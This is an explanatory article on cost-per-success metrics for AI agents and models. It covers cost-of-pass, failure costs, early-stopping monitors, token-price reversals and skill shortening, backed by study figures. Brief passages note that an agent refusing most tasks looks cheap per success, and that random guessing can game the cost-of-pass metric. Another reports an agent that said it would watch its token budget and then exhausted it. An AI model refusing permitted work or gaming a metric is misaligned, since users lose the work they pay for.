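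When an agent has no successes, calculating its cost per success would mean dividing by zero. Erol and colleagues set the cost-of-pass to infinity, while *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* marks the cost as undefined. Undefined is safer after only a few runs, since an agent with a success rate (R) of 10% can easily fail ten times in a row. It also helps to report the amount spent.

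### Expected running time, the older version

Researchers who test optimisation algorithms have used the same calculation since the 1990s. Their algorithms search for the lowest value of a mathematical function, and a run succeeds if it gets close enough to a target value. In place of cost, they usually count how many times the algorithm evaluates the function, because that number doesn't depend on the speed of the computer. They divide the number of evaluations in all runs by the number of successful runs and call the result the expected running time.

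Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, trace the measure to a 1997 paper by K. Price. The name "expected running time" comes from *Real-Parameter Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking 2009*. In *Performance Evaluation of an Advanced Local Search Evolutionary Algorithm*, Auger and Hansen (2005) derive the formula above, with separate costs for failures and successes, by supposing that an algorithm is restarted until it succeeds.

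In one of their tests, on a noisy ten-dimensional function, 7 of 25 runs succeeded, after an average of 53,900 evaluations. The other 18 stopped at the limit of 100,000. Dividing the total evaluations from all 25 runs by the 7 successes gives 311,000 per success. The shortcut of dividing 53,900 by the 28% success rate gives 193,000, which is 38% too low.

Auger and Hansen also derived the variance, which Erol and colleagues leave to future work. In the noisy-function test, the standard deviation was 306,000 evaluations, almost as large as the average. For the agent with $1 attempts and a 20% success rate, the cost-of-pass is $5 with a standard deviation of about $4.50, and roughly one problem in nine takes more than ten attempts. C/R is therefore a poor predictor of the cost of solving any single problem.

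Engineers still use expected running time. *A practical guide to implementing zero-order-hold interplanetary trajectory legs* (2026) applies it to 128 runs of software that plans spacecraft routes. The software performs two kinds of calculation, and the formula weights each by the time it takes, much as the cost calculation for an agent weights each type of token by its price.

*Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) points out that expected running time is sensitive to the rule for stopping a run, since that rule determines how much each failed run adds to the total. The same warning applies to agents. A limit on the length of each run changes both C and R, unlike a limit on the number of attempts. Hansen and colleagues add that a limit imposed only for the benchmark tends to make the result too pessimistic when fewer than half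 the runs succeed.

For agents, the effect of such a limit can be large. *Efficient Agents* (2025), by the OPPO AI Agent Team, tested GPT-4.1 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps to answer. Raising the maximum number of steps from 4 to 12 increased accuracy from 41.8% to 53.3% and the average cost from $0.199 to $0.705. The cost per correct answer therefore rose from $0.48 to $1.32. (The paper is inconsistent about the cost with 12 steps. Another of its tables lists the same accuracy and token count at an average cost of $0.521, which gives $0.98 per correct answer. Either way, the cost per correct answer at least doubled.)

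### The cheapest way to solve each problem

Erol and colleagues based cost-of-pass on the economist Michael Farrell's 1957 theory of productive efficiency. A producer is technically efficient if it can't use less of any input without producing less. It is price efficient if it uses the cheapest mix of inputs at current prices. A producer that is both has the lowest possible cost per unit. Erol and colleagues treat a language model as a producer that turns tokens into correct solutions. They also draw on a 1977 extension of the theory in which output is partly random, because models sometimes fail.

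The idea of a frontier comes from Farrell and means the lowest cost at which any available producer can make the product. For each problem, the frontier cost-of-pass is the lowest C/R among the models. If no model can solve a problem, its frontier cost is infinite, and so is the average for any benchmark that includes it. Adding a human expert to the list of producers avoids this. The expert is assumed to be always right, so the expert's cost is the hourly rate times the time needed. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, that is about 35 minutes at $100 an hour, or $58 per question.

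The researchers tested ten models on up to 128 problems from each of six datasets, with eight attempts per problem. The datasets include two-digit addition, school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2024), and questions that test for social bias (BBQ). The researchers divided the models into reasoning models, large general models, and lightweight models costing less than $1 per million tokens. The table shows the average cost per problem for the best model in each class, using the expert's cost wherever it is lower.

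| Dataset | Expert alone | Best lightweight model | Best large model | Best reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | $0.02 | $0.00005 | $0.0007 | $0.0011 |
| GSM8K | $3.50 | $0.16 | $0.14 | $0.11 |
| BBQ | $0.10 | $0.0074 | $0.0062 | $0.011 |
| GPQA Diamond | $58 | $18.58 | $10.43 | $8.07 |
| MATH-500 | $12 | $1.31 | $0.96 | $0.21 |
| AIME 2024 | $20 | $10.67 | $8.67 | $2.03 |

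The models date from May 2024 to January 2025, so the rankings are out of date. At the time, lightweight models were cheapest for addition, where nearly every model was almost always right, and reasoning models were cheapest for hard mathematics despite their higher prices. The paper's abstract recommends large models for tasks that depend on knowledge. The BBQ results are consistent with this, but the two cheapest models on GPQA Diamond were reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini.

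In the harder rows, most of the cost is the human expert's fee. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and GPT-4o mini's figure of $14.67 is what an expert would charge for 22 of them, averaged over all 30. For o3-mini, about $2.00 of the $2.03 is the expert's charge for three problems, averaged the same way. So on this dataset the frontier figure mainly measures how many problems a model failed in all eight attempts.

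Without the expert, the ranking would be very different. Llama-3.1-8B got only 12.5% of its AIME answers right, but each attempt cost about a fiftieth of a cent, so a correct answer cost less than a fifth of a cent. o3-mini was right 77% of the time, and a correct answer cost about 2.6 cents. With the expert included, Llama-3.1-8B costs $15.33 per problem and o3-mini costs $2.03. The expert's fee penalizes a model for leaving a problem unsolved, while plain cost per success includes no such penalty.

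The size of that penalty affects the results. When Erol and colleagues used Indian wages, which cut the expert's fee for an AIME problem from $20 to $4.55, o1 dropped from second place to fourth because its attempts cost about $0.52 each and avoiding the expert now saved less. The calculation also doesn't charge for a model's failed attempts on problems that go to the expert, which assumes the user knows in advance which problems those are. This hardly matters for models that cost a fraction of a cent per attempt, but it makes o1's figure somewhat too low.

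Erol and colleagues also tracked the frontier cost across all models as new ones appeared. They fitted curves that level off at a floor. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the part of the cost above that floor halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024.

They tested agents on a smaller scale, with 16 customer-service tasks from the benchmark Tau-bench and four runs per task. A human agent would cost $2.06 per task. With a human as the fallback, the cost ranged from $1.22 for GPT-4o to $1.89 for Llama-3.1-405B, and choosing the cheapest option for each task lowered it to $0.73. All nine models saved money, but 16 tasks are too few to rank them.

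Asking a model the same question three or four times and taking the most common answer did not lower the cost per successful task on any of the six datasets. This is unsurprising, because three votes triple the cost per attempt (C) and so lower C/R only if they more than triple the success rate (R). That is impossible for any problem the model already gets right at least a third of the time.

Erol and colleagues also show that random guessing can score well under their own framework. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions is right a quarter of the time, so its cost-of-pass is four times the cost of a guess. When they set up Llama-3.1-8B to guess on GPQA Diamond, its cost-of-pass was $0.00021, compared with $8.07 for the best real result. The guesses are useless because a buyer who doesn't already know the answers can't tell which guesses are correct. Their suggested remedies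 include leaving guessers out of the comparison, asking each question several times with the options shuffled, and charging for wrong answers.

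## What goes wrong when failed and successful runs are averaged?

An average over successful runs leaves out the cost of failures, and an average over all runs hides how much of the money went on them. It is more informative to average the two groups separately. The formula for retries also works for a whole benchmark, with the pass rate p in place of the success rate R:

cost per success = S + ((1 − p) / p) × F

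As before, S and F are the average costs of a successful and a failed run. The fraction (1 − p)/p, where p is the pass rate, is the number of failures per success. It is 1/9 at a pass rate of 90%, 1 at 50%, and 9 at 10%.

### A cheap success can hide expensive failures

Suppose agents A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks once. A completes 60 at an average of $0.50 and fails 40 at an average of $2.00. B completes 50 at $0.80 and fails 50 at $0.40. (These numbers are invented.)

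| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a successful run | $0.50 | $0.80 |
| Average cost of a failed run | $2.00 | $0.40 |
| Failures per success | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Cost per run | $1.10 | $0.60 |
| Cost per success | $1.83 | $1.20 |

A's successful runs cost less on average than B's, but for each success, A's user also pays $1.33 for failed runs, compared with $0.40 for B's user. B is therefore cheaper per run and per success, although A completes ten more tasks, which may be worth paying for.

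Dividing S by the pass rate, the mistake described earlier, makes the comparison worse. It gives $0.83 for A and $1.60 for B, so A seems to cost about half as much as B, but A actually costs about 50% more.

Two groups of runs can have the same pass rate but very different failure costs. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, agents used either ordinary command-line tools or a catalogue of tools provided through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. Each group failed 3 of 19 runs. The failures cost $0.06 with the command line, or 2.2% of that group's spending, and $0.41 with MCP, or 12.9%. Three failures per group are too few to attribute the difference to MCP, especially since the MCP failures happened to involve more expensive configurations. MCP's share had been above 40% until the researchers found that their own configuration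 error had caused an expensive failure.

### How much more do failures cost?

Most studies of coding agents find that failures cost more than successes, but the size of the gap varies widely. Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Effi*, ran five harnesses with three models each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Failed runs used more tokens than successful ones in 14 of the 15 combinations. The last column of this table applies the formula to four of them, with tokens in place of dollars:

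| Harness and model | Pass rate | Average successful run | Average failed run | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 1.87 million | 8.87 million | 81.7 million |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3-32B | 28% | 0.38 million | 0.52 million | 1.7 million |
| OpenHands, Llama-3.3-70B | 20% | 0.24 million | 1.07 million | 4.5 million |
| Agentless, Qwen3-32B | 48% | 0.05 million | 0.08 million | 0.14 million |

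In SWE-agent, a successful run with GPT-4o-mini used about five times as many tokens as one with Qwen3-32B. When failed runs are included, GPT-4o-mini used almost fifty times as many tokens per success, because it failed nine times for each success and its failed runs were long. These models are old and small, and GPT-4o-mini solved only five of the 50 tasks, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

The number of tokens a failed run uses depends a lot on the harness. Agentless and its smaller version, Agentless-mini, make nearly the same number of calls whether or not they succeed. Their failed runs used between 24% fewer and 46% more tokens than their successful ones. In the other three harnesses, the number of calls varies more, and failed runs used between 1.4 and 13 times as many tokens as successful ones.

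The limit on each run matters too. Fan and colleagues stopped SWE-agent at $1 per task, and $1 buys far more tokens from a cheap model like GPT-4o-mini than from an expensive one. The 8.87 million tokens therefore partly reflect the price of the model. (At the prices listed in the paper, that many tokens cost at least $1.33, so the harness must have calculated the cost differently or stopped late.)

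Other studies found smaller gaps. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), which tested 35 successive releases of a coding harness, reports averages of 258,700 tokens for solved tasks and 697,700 for unsolved ones. The unsolved tasks took 1.8 times as many tool calls but 2.7 times as many tokens, as one would expect if each call resends a growing history. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) counted steps rather than tokens and found that failed runs were 12.6% to 18.5% longer with SWE-agent and 31.0% to 82.5% longer with OpenHands.

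### Bad runs or hard tasks?

Failed runs may be long because the agent went astray, or because agents fail mostly on hard tasks, which take longer even when the agent succeeds. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, tried to separate these explanations using 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. For each agent, failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than successful ones. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the agents that succeeded took about 10% more steps than those that failed.

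This suggests that much of the gap comes from the difficulty of the tasks. But comparing different agents on one task can also mislead, since better agents may be more thorough. To rule out both explanations, Bai and colleagues had each agent attempt the same task four times and ranked its runs from cheapest to most expensive. Accuracy rose a little between the cheapest run and the second-cheapest, then levelled off. If agents spent much more whenever they were failing, the most expensive runs should have been clearly less accurate than the cheapest. So for these models, difficulty probably explains most of the gap, although the expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files.

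On longer tasks, runs that use more tokens may be slightly less likely to pass. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) ranks the runs at each task by token use. The fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. These runs came from different models and harnesses, so failure itself may not explain the difference. The pattern also varies by task. On a task that involved rewriting code between the machine-learning libraries JAX and PyTorch, passing runs used about a quarter as many tokens as failing ones.

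Tasks that no agent solves account for only part of the wasted compute. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, every agent failed on 55 of the 500 tasks (11%). These tasks took 12.4% of the total compute, so agents used only slightly more on them than on the average task. They would also have been hard to identify in advance. Twelve of them needed a change of ten lines or fewer in a single file, and human annotators had expected each to take under an hour.

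### Each agent's successes are a different set of tasks

When two agents solve different tasks, averaging over each agent's successes compares different work. In *SWE-smith* (2025), a small open model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, averaged 24.9 steps on the tasks it solved, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 29.1 on the tasks it solved. On the tasks both solved, the averages were 24.8 and 25.6. About four fifths of the apparent difference arose because Claude had also solved some longer tasks.

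Selection can even reverse a ranking. The results of agents A and B might break down like this:

| Tasks | Number | A's average cost | B's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both solve | 30 | $0.80 | $0.70 |
| Only A solves | 30 | $0.20 | $0.40 (fails) |
| Only B solves | 20 | $2.00 (fails) | $0.95 |
| Neither solves | 20 | $2.00 (fails) | $0.40 (fails) |

All the earlier averages still hold, including the average cost of a success, which is $0.50 for A and $0.80 for B. But B is cheaper on the 30 tasks that both agents solve. A's average is low because it includes 30 other tasks that are very easy for A and that B can't solve.

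Comparing only the tasks that both agents solve removes this effect and shows which agent does the same work for less, but it discards most of the data. Those 30 tasks account for $24 of A's $110 and include none of its expensive failures.

The 20 tasks that neither agent solves show how much each spends before it stops, and they account for $32 of the $50 difference in total spending. The choice of agent changes the outcome on the 50 tasks that only one agent solves. A spends $46 on these for 30 successes and B spends $31 for 20, about $1.55 per success for each. A user who will give the agent all 100 kinds of task needs the total, and the breakdown helps explain it.

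Bai and colleagues compared eight models' token usage on the 230 tasks that all of them solved and the 100 that all of them failed. Models generally used more tokens on the shared failures than on the shared successes. The increase was under 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about 2 million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably recognise an unsolvable task, so they keep exploring, retrying and rereading.

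The tasks that every model failed are harder, so the increase in tokens doesn't measure the effect of failing alone. But every model faced the same two sets of tasks, so the choice of tasks can't explain why the increase was so much larger for Kimi K2. Some of the difference may be proportional, because Kimi K2 also uses more tokens on the tasks that every model solved. Any benefit from its extra tokens would have to appear in the remaining 170 tasks, which some models solved and others didn't, but Kimi K2 had the lowest overall accuracy of the eight models.

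The set of tasks that every agent solved also depends on which agents are compared. In SWE-bench Verified, 46% of tasks were solved by all eight of Bai and colleagues' models, but only 29 tasks, or 6%, were solved by all 19 of Mehtiyev and Assunção's agents. Adding one weak agent can remove most of the tasks on which the strong agents can be compared.

### Pooling easy and hard tasks

Even for a single agent, cost per success can have more than one correct average when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of solving one task and a 10% chance of solving another, and each attempt costs $1. If it tries each task once, it spends $2 and solves one task on average, so the pooled cost is $2.00 per success. The cost-of-pass is $1.11 for the easy task and $10 for the hard one, with a mean of $5.56. The pooled cost applies to a user who runs each task once and accepts the failures,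 while the mean cost-of-pass applies to one who reruns each task until the agent solves it.

Between these extremes, the result depends on the number of retries:

| Maximum attempts per task | Average spending | Average tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | 1.00 | $2.00 |
| 3 | $3.82 | 1.27 | $3.01 |
| 10 | $7.62 | 1.65 | $4.62 |
| No limit | $11.11 | 2.00 | $5.56 |

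A retry limit affects the cost per solved task here because the easy task is usually finished after one attempt and nearly all the later spending goes on the hard one. With a single task and independent attempts, the limit would have no effect. A single attempt at each task can't distinguish this agent from one with a 50% chance on both tasks. Both have a pooled cost of $2.00, but the second agent's cost would stay at $2.00 however many retries the user allowed.

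If every attempt costs C, the pooled cost is C divided by the average success probability. The mean cost-of-pass is C times the average of 1/p, where p is each task's success probability. The mean is higher than the pooled cost unless every task has the same p, and the gap is greatest when some tasks are nearly impossible. A task with no chance of success makes the mean infinite, as in Erol and colleagues' framework, but adds only the price of one attempt to the pooled total.

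The chance that a single problem is still unsolved falls exponentially with the number of attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that for a large, varied set of problems, the unsolved share falls only as a power of the number of attempts, under mild assumptions about how many very hard problems the set contains. Retries therefore stop being worthwhile much sooner than one would expect from the average pass rate. After ten attempts at each task, the agent with a 90% chance on one task and a 10% chance on the other still has 17% of its tasks unsolved on average, compared with 0.1% for the agent with a 50% chance on both.

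Researchers in optimisation disagree about how much pooling is acceptable. Hansen and colleagues pool runs on different versions of the same function because they assume the versions are about equally difficult. They don't average over different functions, because the hardest would dominate the result. *Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems* (2017) calls even pooling versions "very questionable" and recommends at least five to ten runs on each version.

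Tasks in an agent benchmark differ far more than versions of one function, so the pooled cost depends heavily on the mix. With three easy tasks for each hard one, the agent in the example would have a pooled cost of $1.43, and with three hard tasks for each easy one, $3.33. Repeated runs make it possible to report costs task by task, but they are expensive, and even ten may produce no success on a hard task. (Keeping only tasks of middling difficulty would avoid this but introduce a bias of its own.)

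### When does it pay to stop a run early?

Agent A's main problem is the cost of its failures, which a spending cap would reduce. Suppose the harness stops every run at $1.00, and no successful run by either agent costs more than that. If all 40 of A's failures reach the cap, they cost $40 instead of $80. A's total falls to $70 and its cost per success to $1.17, slightly below B's $1.20, even though A uses the same model and solves the same tasks as before.

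The cap is less attractive if it also stops runs that would have succeeded. Suppose ten of A's successful runs would have cost $2.00 each. The cap stops them at $1.00, so A completes 50 tasks for $60, the same as B. A's cost per success still falls from $1.83 to $1.20, but it completes ten fewer tasks.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give the general condition. Stopping early lowers cost per success if

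g > m + r

where g is the share of spending that it avoids, m is the cost of monitoring the runs as a share of the original spending, and r is the share of successes that it loses. When the cap costs A ten successes, g is 45%, m is zero and r is 17%, so the condition holds. It guarantees only a lower cost per success, and a user may still value the lost tasks more than the savings.

Liang and colleagues trained small language models to predict failure from an agent's recent steps. Their monitor checks a run at step 5 and every three steps after that, and stops it if the predicted risk of failure is too high. They tested it by replaying complete runs on SWE-bench Verified and on part of SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks with more expensive runs.

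| Tasks and agent's model | Failures stopped | Successes kept | Change in cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.0% | 99.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 100.0% | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5% | 72.2% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.8% | 91.6% | −30.6% |

The 24.2% saving in cost per successful task is less impressive than it looks, because the monitor stopped 40 runs that would have succeeded and only 30 that would have failed. Spending fell by about 45%, but completed tasks fell from 144 to 104. Liang and colleagues had set the threshold to lose at most 5% of successes on other tasks. They suggest that the monitor lost so many more here partly because successful runs on Pro were longer, which gave it more chances to stop them by mistake.

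For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Pro, the saving was larger and far fewer successes were lost. On Verified, the savings were small or absent. Even the 4.5% saving may be an overestimate, because Liang and colleagues charged the agents' cached input at the full price. Caching would make the runs cheaper but not the monitor. If it cut the cost of the runs to a quarter, roughly as in the 30-call example, the saving would almost disappear.

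Large models are expensive to use as monitors. On Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol's checks cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 spent on the runs themselves. Claude Opus 5 was the best at predicting failure. On Claude Sonnet 4.6's Verified runs, it avoided 16.0% of the spending, but its checks cost 44.9% of the original total, so the cost per success rose by 34.7%.

A monitor that predicts failure may also be detecting hard tasks instead of bad runs, as Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. Studies usually score these monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. In one of their examples, an agent solved one task from the Django web framework nine times out of ten and another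 only once in ten. A predictor that scores each run only by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Among runs of the same task, its AUROC is 0.50, no better than guessing.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing runs of the same task by the same model. They estimate that stopping runs becomes worthwhile at a score of about 0.84 to 0.93, and that deciding in advance how much to spend on each task is a better use of a fixed budget. StopLoss scored 0.56 to 0.62 on a mix of different tasks, so some of its success may come from recognising hard tasks. Recognising them can still save money for a user who tries each task once, but it is less useful for deciding whether to abandon a run and restart the task, because the task would be just as hard the second time.

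The agent can also monitor its own runs. In *BAGEN* (2026), the harness prompts the model at each turn to say whether it can still finish, and stops the run if the answer is no. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. For agent A, whose failures account for 73% of its spending, savings of that size would easily outweigh the lost successes. Agents that rarely fail have little to gain from early stopping. An agent that passes 90% of its runs and spends as much on a failed run as on a successful one would save about 3% to 6% of its total spending and lose 2% to 5% of its successes.

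### Cheap failures, timeouts and caps

An agent that refuses most tasks can look cheap per success as well as per run. If a third agent completes only the ten easiest of the 100 tasks, at $0.20 each, and refuses the other 90 at $0.01 each, its cost per success is $0.29, much lower than A's or B's.

Some early failures are also close to success. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, divides failed runs into those that used all 50 steps, those that gave up, and those that stopped too early with most of the work done. In one run, GPT-5.4 correctly reported the price and arrival time of a ride but stopped after eight steps without pressing the button to request it. A slightly longer run would probably have succeeded and lowered the cost per success.

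At the other extreme, an agent may repeat itself until it reaches the limit. In one iOSWorld setting, half of the open model Qwen3.5's failures involved loops, including one in which it repeated the same swipe 38 times. A simple check for repeated actions can catch these loops, but with stronger models it mistakes ordinary scrolling for a loop.

Step limits can also cut off successful runs. In *SWE-smith*, SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 31 tasks after 40 steps or more, so a 40-step limit could have lost up to 31 successes. A run that reaches the limit can still succeed, because SWE-agent submits whatever changes the model has made by then.

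In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn a language model's ability into something much cheaper to run. Of 60 runs, 21 reached their token budget, and 13 of those had already delivered the required output file. The other eight produced nothing, although the agents had tools for tracking the budget. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it needed to watch the budget, then launched a script that made thousands of model calls and soon used up the rest.

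Researchers must also decide how to count runs that time out. Xu and Wu count a timeout as a failure and calculate the cost from the tokens recorded in each run. Leaving timeouts out would make an agent look better than it is. If ten of A's $2.00 failures were timeouts and a benchmark dropped them, A's pass rate would rise from 60% to 67% and its cost per success would fall from $1.83 to $1.50. The user's bill would still be $110.

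## Does a lower token price or a shorter prompt make a solved task cheaper?

A lower token price makes solved tasks cheaper only if the agent doesn't use many more tokens or fail much more often. If two agents use the types of token in the same proportions, and all of one agent's prices differ from the other's by the same factor, then

ratio of costs per success = (price ratio × token ratio) / pass-rate ratio

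Suppose one model costs half as much per token as another, uses 1.5 times as many tokens, and completes 40% of tasks instead of 60%. Its cost per run is 25% lower, but its cost per success is 12.5% higher. A shorter prompt saves tokens directly, but it can also raise the cost per success because the agent may then make more calls or fail more often.

### How often does the cheaper model cost more?

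Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared the listed prices of eight models with what the models cost to run. The first version, from March 2026, used nine sets of single questions on subjects such as competition mathematics, programming and general knowledge. When every pair of models was compared on every set, the model with the lower listed price cost more to run in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%).

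Gemini 3 Flash, for example, cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 and $14. Yet running the nine sets cost $643 with Gemini 3 Flash and $527 with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's output tokens cost 4.7 times as much, but Gemini 3 Flash generated 6.1 times as many reasoning tokens.

The same thing happened on a single contest problem about a lottery, which both models solved:

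| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
| Visible output tokens | 562 | 586 |
| Cost of all output | $0.0143 | $0.0370 |
| Cost of visible output only | $0.0079 | $0.0018 |

The study's text gives 562 as GPT-5.2's number of reasoning tokens, but the figure beside it shows that this was the length of the visible answer. A single problem is weak evidence, because the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7 when Chen and colleagues repeated a question with the same model.

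To test whether reasoning tokens caused the reversals in general, they set the price of those tokens to zero and recalculated every cost, as in the last row of the table. The average number of reversals among the 28 pairs of models fell from 6.1 to 1.8 per question set. They also report that Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, rose from 0.563 to 0.873. This is the same result in another form, because with 28 pairs and no ties, tau equals 1 − 2r/28, where r is the number of reversals.

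The test shows which tokens account for the reversals, but not what would happen if the models stopped reasoning. They would probably get more answers wrong or do the same work in their visible output. The test was also quite likely to succeed, because all the models receive the same questions. Once reasoning is free, most of the remaining differences in cost come from listed prices and the length of the visible answers.

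### Where the 55 reversals come from

The study lists each model's cost on each set, so it is possible to recount the reversals by pair. Most of them involve one model or two closely priced pairs:

| Pairs of models (listed price) | Reversals | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and any other model | 25 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro ($14.00) and GPT-5.2 ($15.75) | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash ($3.50) and Kimi K2.5 ($3.60) | 7 | 9 |
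| All other pairs | 14 | 171 |

In the study's largest reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, despite Gemini's lower listed price. Gemini reasoned at length, whereas Haiku apparently ran without extended reasoning, because Chen and colleagues contrast it with "models that all employ extended thinking".

The listed price is the sum of the input and output prices, which weights them equally. Gemini 3.1 Pro charged $2 for input and $12 for output, while GPT-5.2 charged $1.75 and $14, so which is cheaper depends on the mix of tokens. The output price matters more for single questions, but GPT-5.2 cost less on all nine sets even though its output price was higher. These reversals are therefore real, although the two listed prices were close.

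That leaves 14 reversals in 171 comparisons between other models whose listed prices differed more clearly. This 8% rate is much lower than the 21.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash was involved in eight of the 14 reversals.

Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, points out two further limits: each model ran at only one reasoning setting, and the study analysed cost separately from quality. A reversal in cost therefore may not be a reversal in cost per success. Suppose a low-priced model costs 4 cents per question and is right 90% of the time, while a high-priced model costs 3 cents and is right 50% of the time. The low-priced model costs more per question but less per correct answer (4.4 cents versus 6). Separating cost from quality makes Haiku's low costs especially hard to interpret, because a model that hardly reasons may get many of the harder questions wrong.

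### Agents can also take more turns

The second version of the study, from May 2026, covers 12 tasks, including some for agents. Chen and colleagues found reversals in 32% of the comparisons, and Moon reports that there were 336 comparisons. If the second version simply added three agent tasks to the original nine, and those nine still had 55 reversals, the agent tasks would have had about 53 reversals in 84 comparisons, or 63%. This is a rough guess because the models changed too. For example, GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2 in the main comparison.

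Chen and colleagues used the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide each difference in cost among its causes. The method changes one factor at a time from the first model's value to the second's, in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect across the orders. Suppose agent A makes 10 calls at 10 cents each, for $1.00, and agent B makes 30 calls at 5 cents each, for $1.50. Changing the number of calls first adds $2.00, and then changing the price subtracts $1.50. In the other order, the price subtracts $0.50 and the calls add $1.00. On average, the extra calls add $1.50 and the lower price saves $1.00, for a net difference of $0.50.

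They found that the main causes were reasoning tokens and the number of turns, where a turn is one call to the model and the action that follows. One model could take ten times as many turns as another on the same task. In the earlier 30-call example, doubling the number of calls multiplied the cost by 2.6 with caching, so a model with half the token prices would still cost about 30% more if it needed 60 calls.

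*TurnCost* (2026), a study of recorded coding runs, supports the emphasis on the number of turns, which explained 84% of the variance in the logarithm of a run's cost. The average size of the tool results explained only 4%.

Price can still matter more when models' prices are far apart, because a model with prices ten times lower than another's has to use ten times as many tokens to cost the same. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, the average cost per run ranged from $0.26 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to $3.26 for Kimi K3, and it followed token prices more closely than it followed the number of steps. The pricing method is unlikely to explain this result, because it leaves out caching discounts. That overstates the cost of rereading, and therefore of extra steps, which would tie cost more closely to the number of steps.

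### Price changes and cost per task in late 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing firm, introduced a cost-per-task figure in June 2026. The figure is the total cost of running the firm's Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, divided by the number of tasks. It counts tasks the model failed, so it is a cost per run rather than per successful task.

The cost per task can rise even when a token price falls. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic lowered the price of cache reads from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, but in September Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $3.76 per task, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 generated about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Without the price cut, it would have cost about $5.16 per task. The $1.40 saving implies that it read about 1.9 million tokens from the cache per task on average.

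GPT-6 Astra had high token prices but a comparatively low cost per task. At $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, it was 2.5 times as expensive per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its cache reads cost $1 per million tokens, four times as much as Fable 5.1's. Artificial Analysis found that it tied with Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index at about 40% of the cost per task. The two also tied on a separate index for coding agents, where GPT-6 Astra cost about 60% as much because it used the fewest tokens of any agent tested. If equal scores mean that the models solved similar numbers of tasks, their costs per success differ by about the same ratios.

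Artificial Analysis reported in November that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

### Shorter instructions, same bill

Developers often shorten an agent's instructions to save money. Xu and Wu tested this in July 2026 by comparing the original skills described earlier with five shortened versions on GPT-5.4-mini, again with three runs on each of the 40 tasks. A program made one version by deleting some sentences. A language model made three others by rewriting the skill, either as plain text or under headings. The fifth gave the agent only a selection of the material.

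| Skill | Length in tokens | Total tokens per task | Pass rate | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,550 | 47,529 | 42.5% | $0.0062 | $0.0146 |
| Some sentences deleted | 3,566 | 46,089 | 44.2% | $0.0066 | $0.0149 |
| Plain-text rewrite | 2,785 | 50,726 | 37.5% | $0.0066 | $0.0176 |
| Rewrite with headings, by GPT-5.5 | 2,981 | 48,981 | 29.2% | $0.0075 | $0.0257 |
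| Rewrite with headings, by GPT-5.4-mini | 2,525 | 49,695 | 32.5% | $0.0070 | $0.0215 |
| Selection only | 2,080 | 46,072 | 34.2% | $0.0071 | $0.0208 |

The original skills were the longest and the cheapest, both per task and per success. Giving the agent only a selection shortened the skill by 54% but raised the cost per success by 42%, mostly because the pass rate was lower. None of the tested differences in pass rate between skill versions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking of the shortened versions is uncertain, but none of them saved money. The language-model rewrites also cost $5.40 to prepare for the 40 tasks, or 13.5 cents per task, which would pay for about 22 runs with the original skill.

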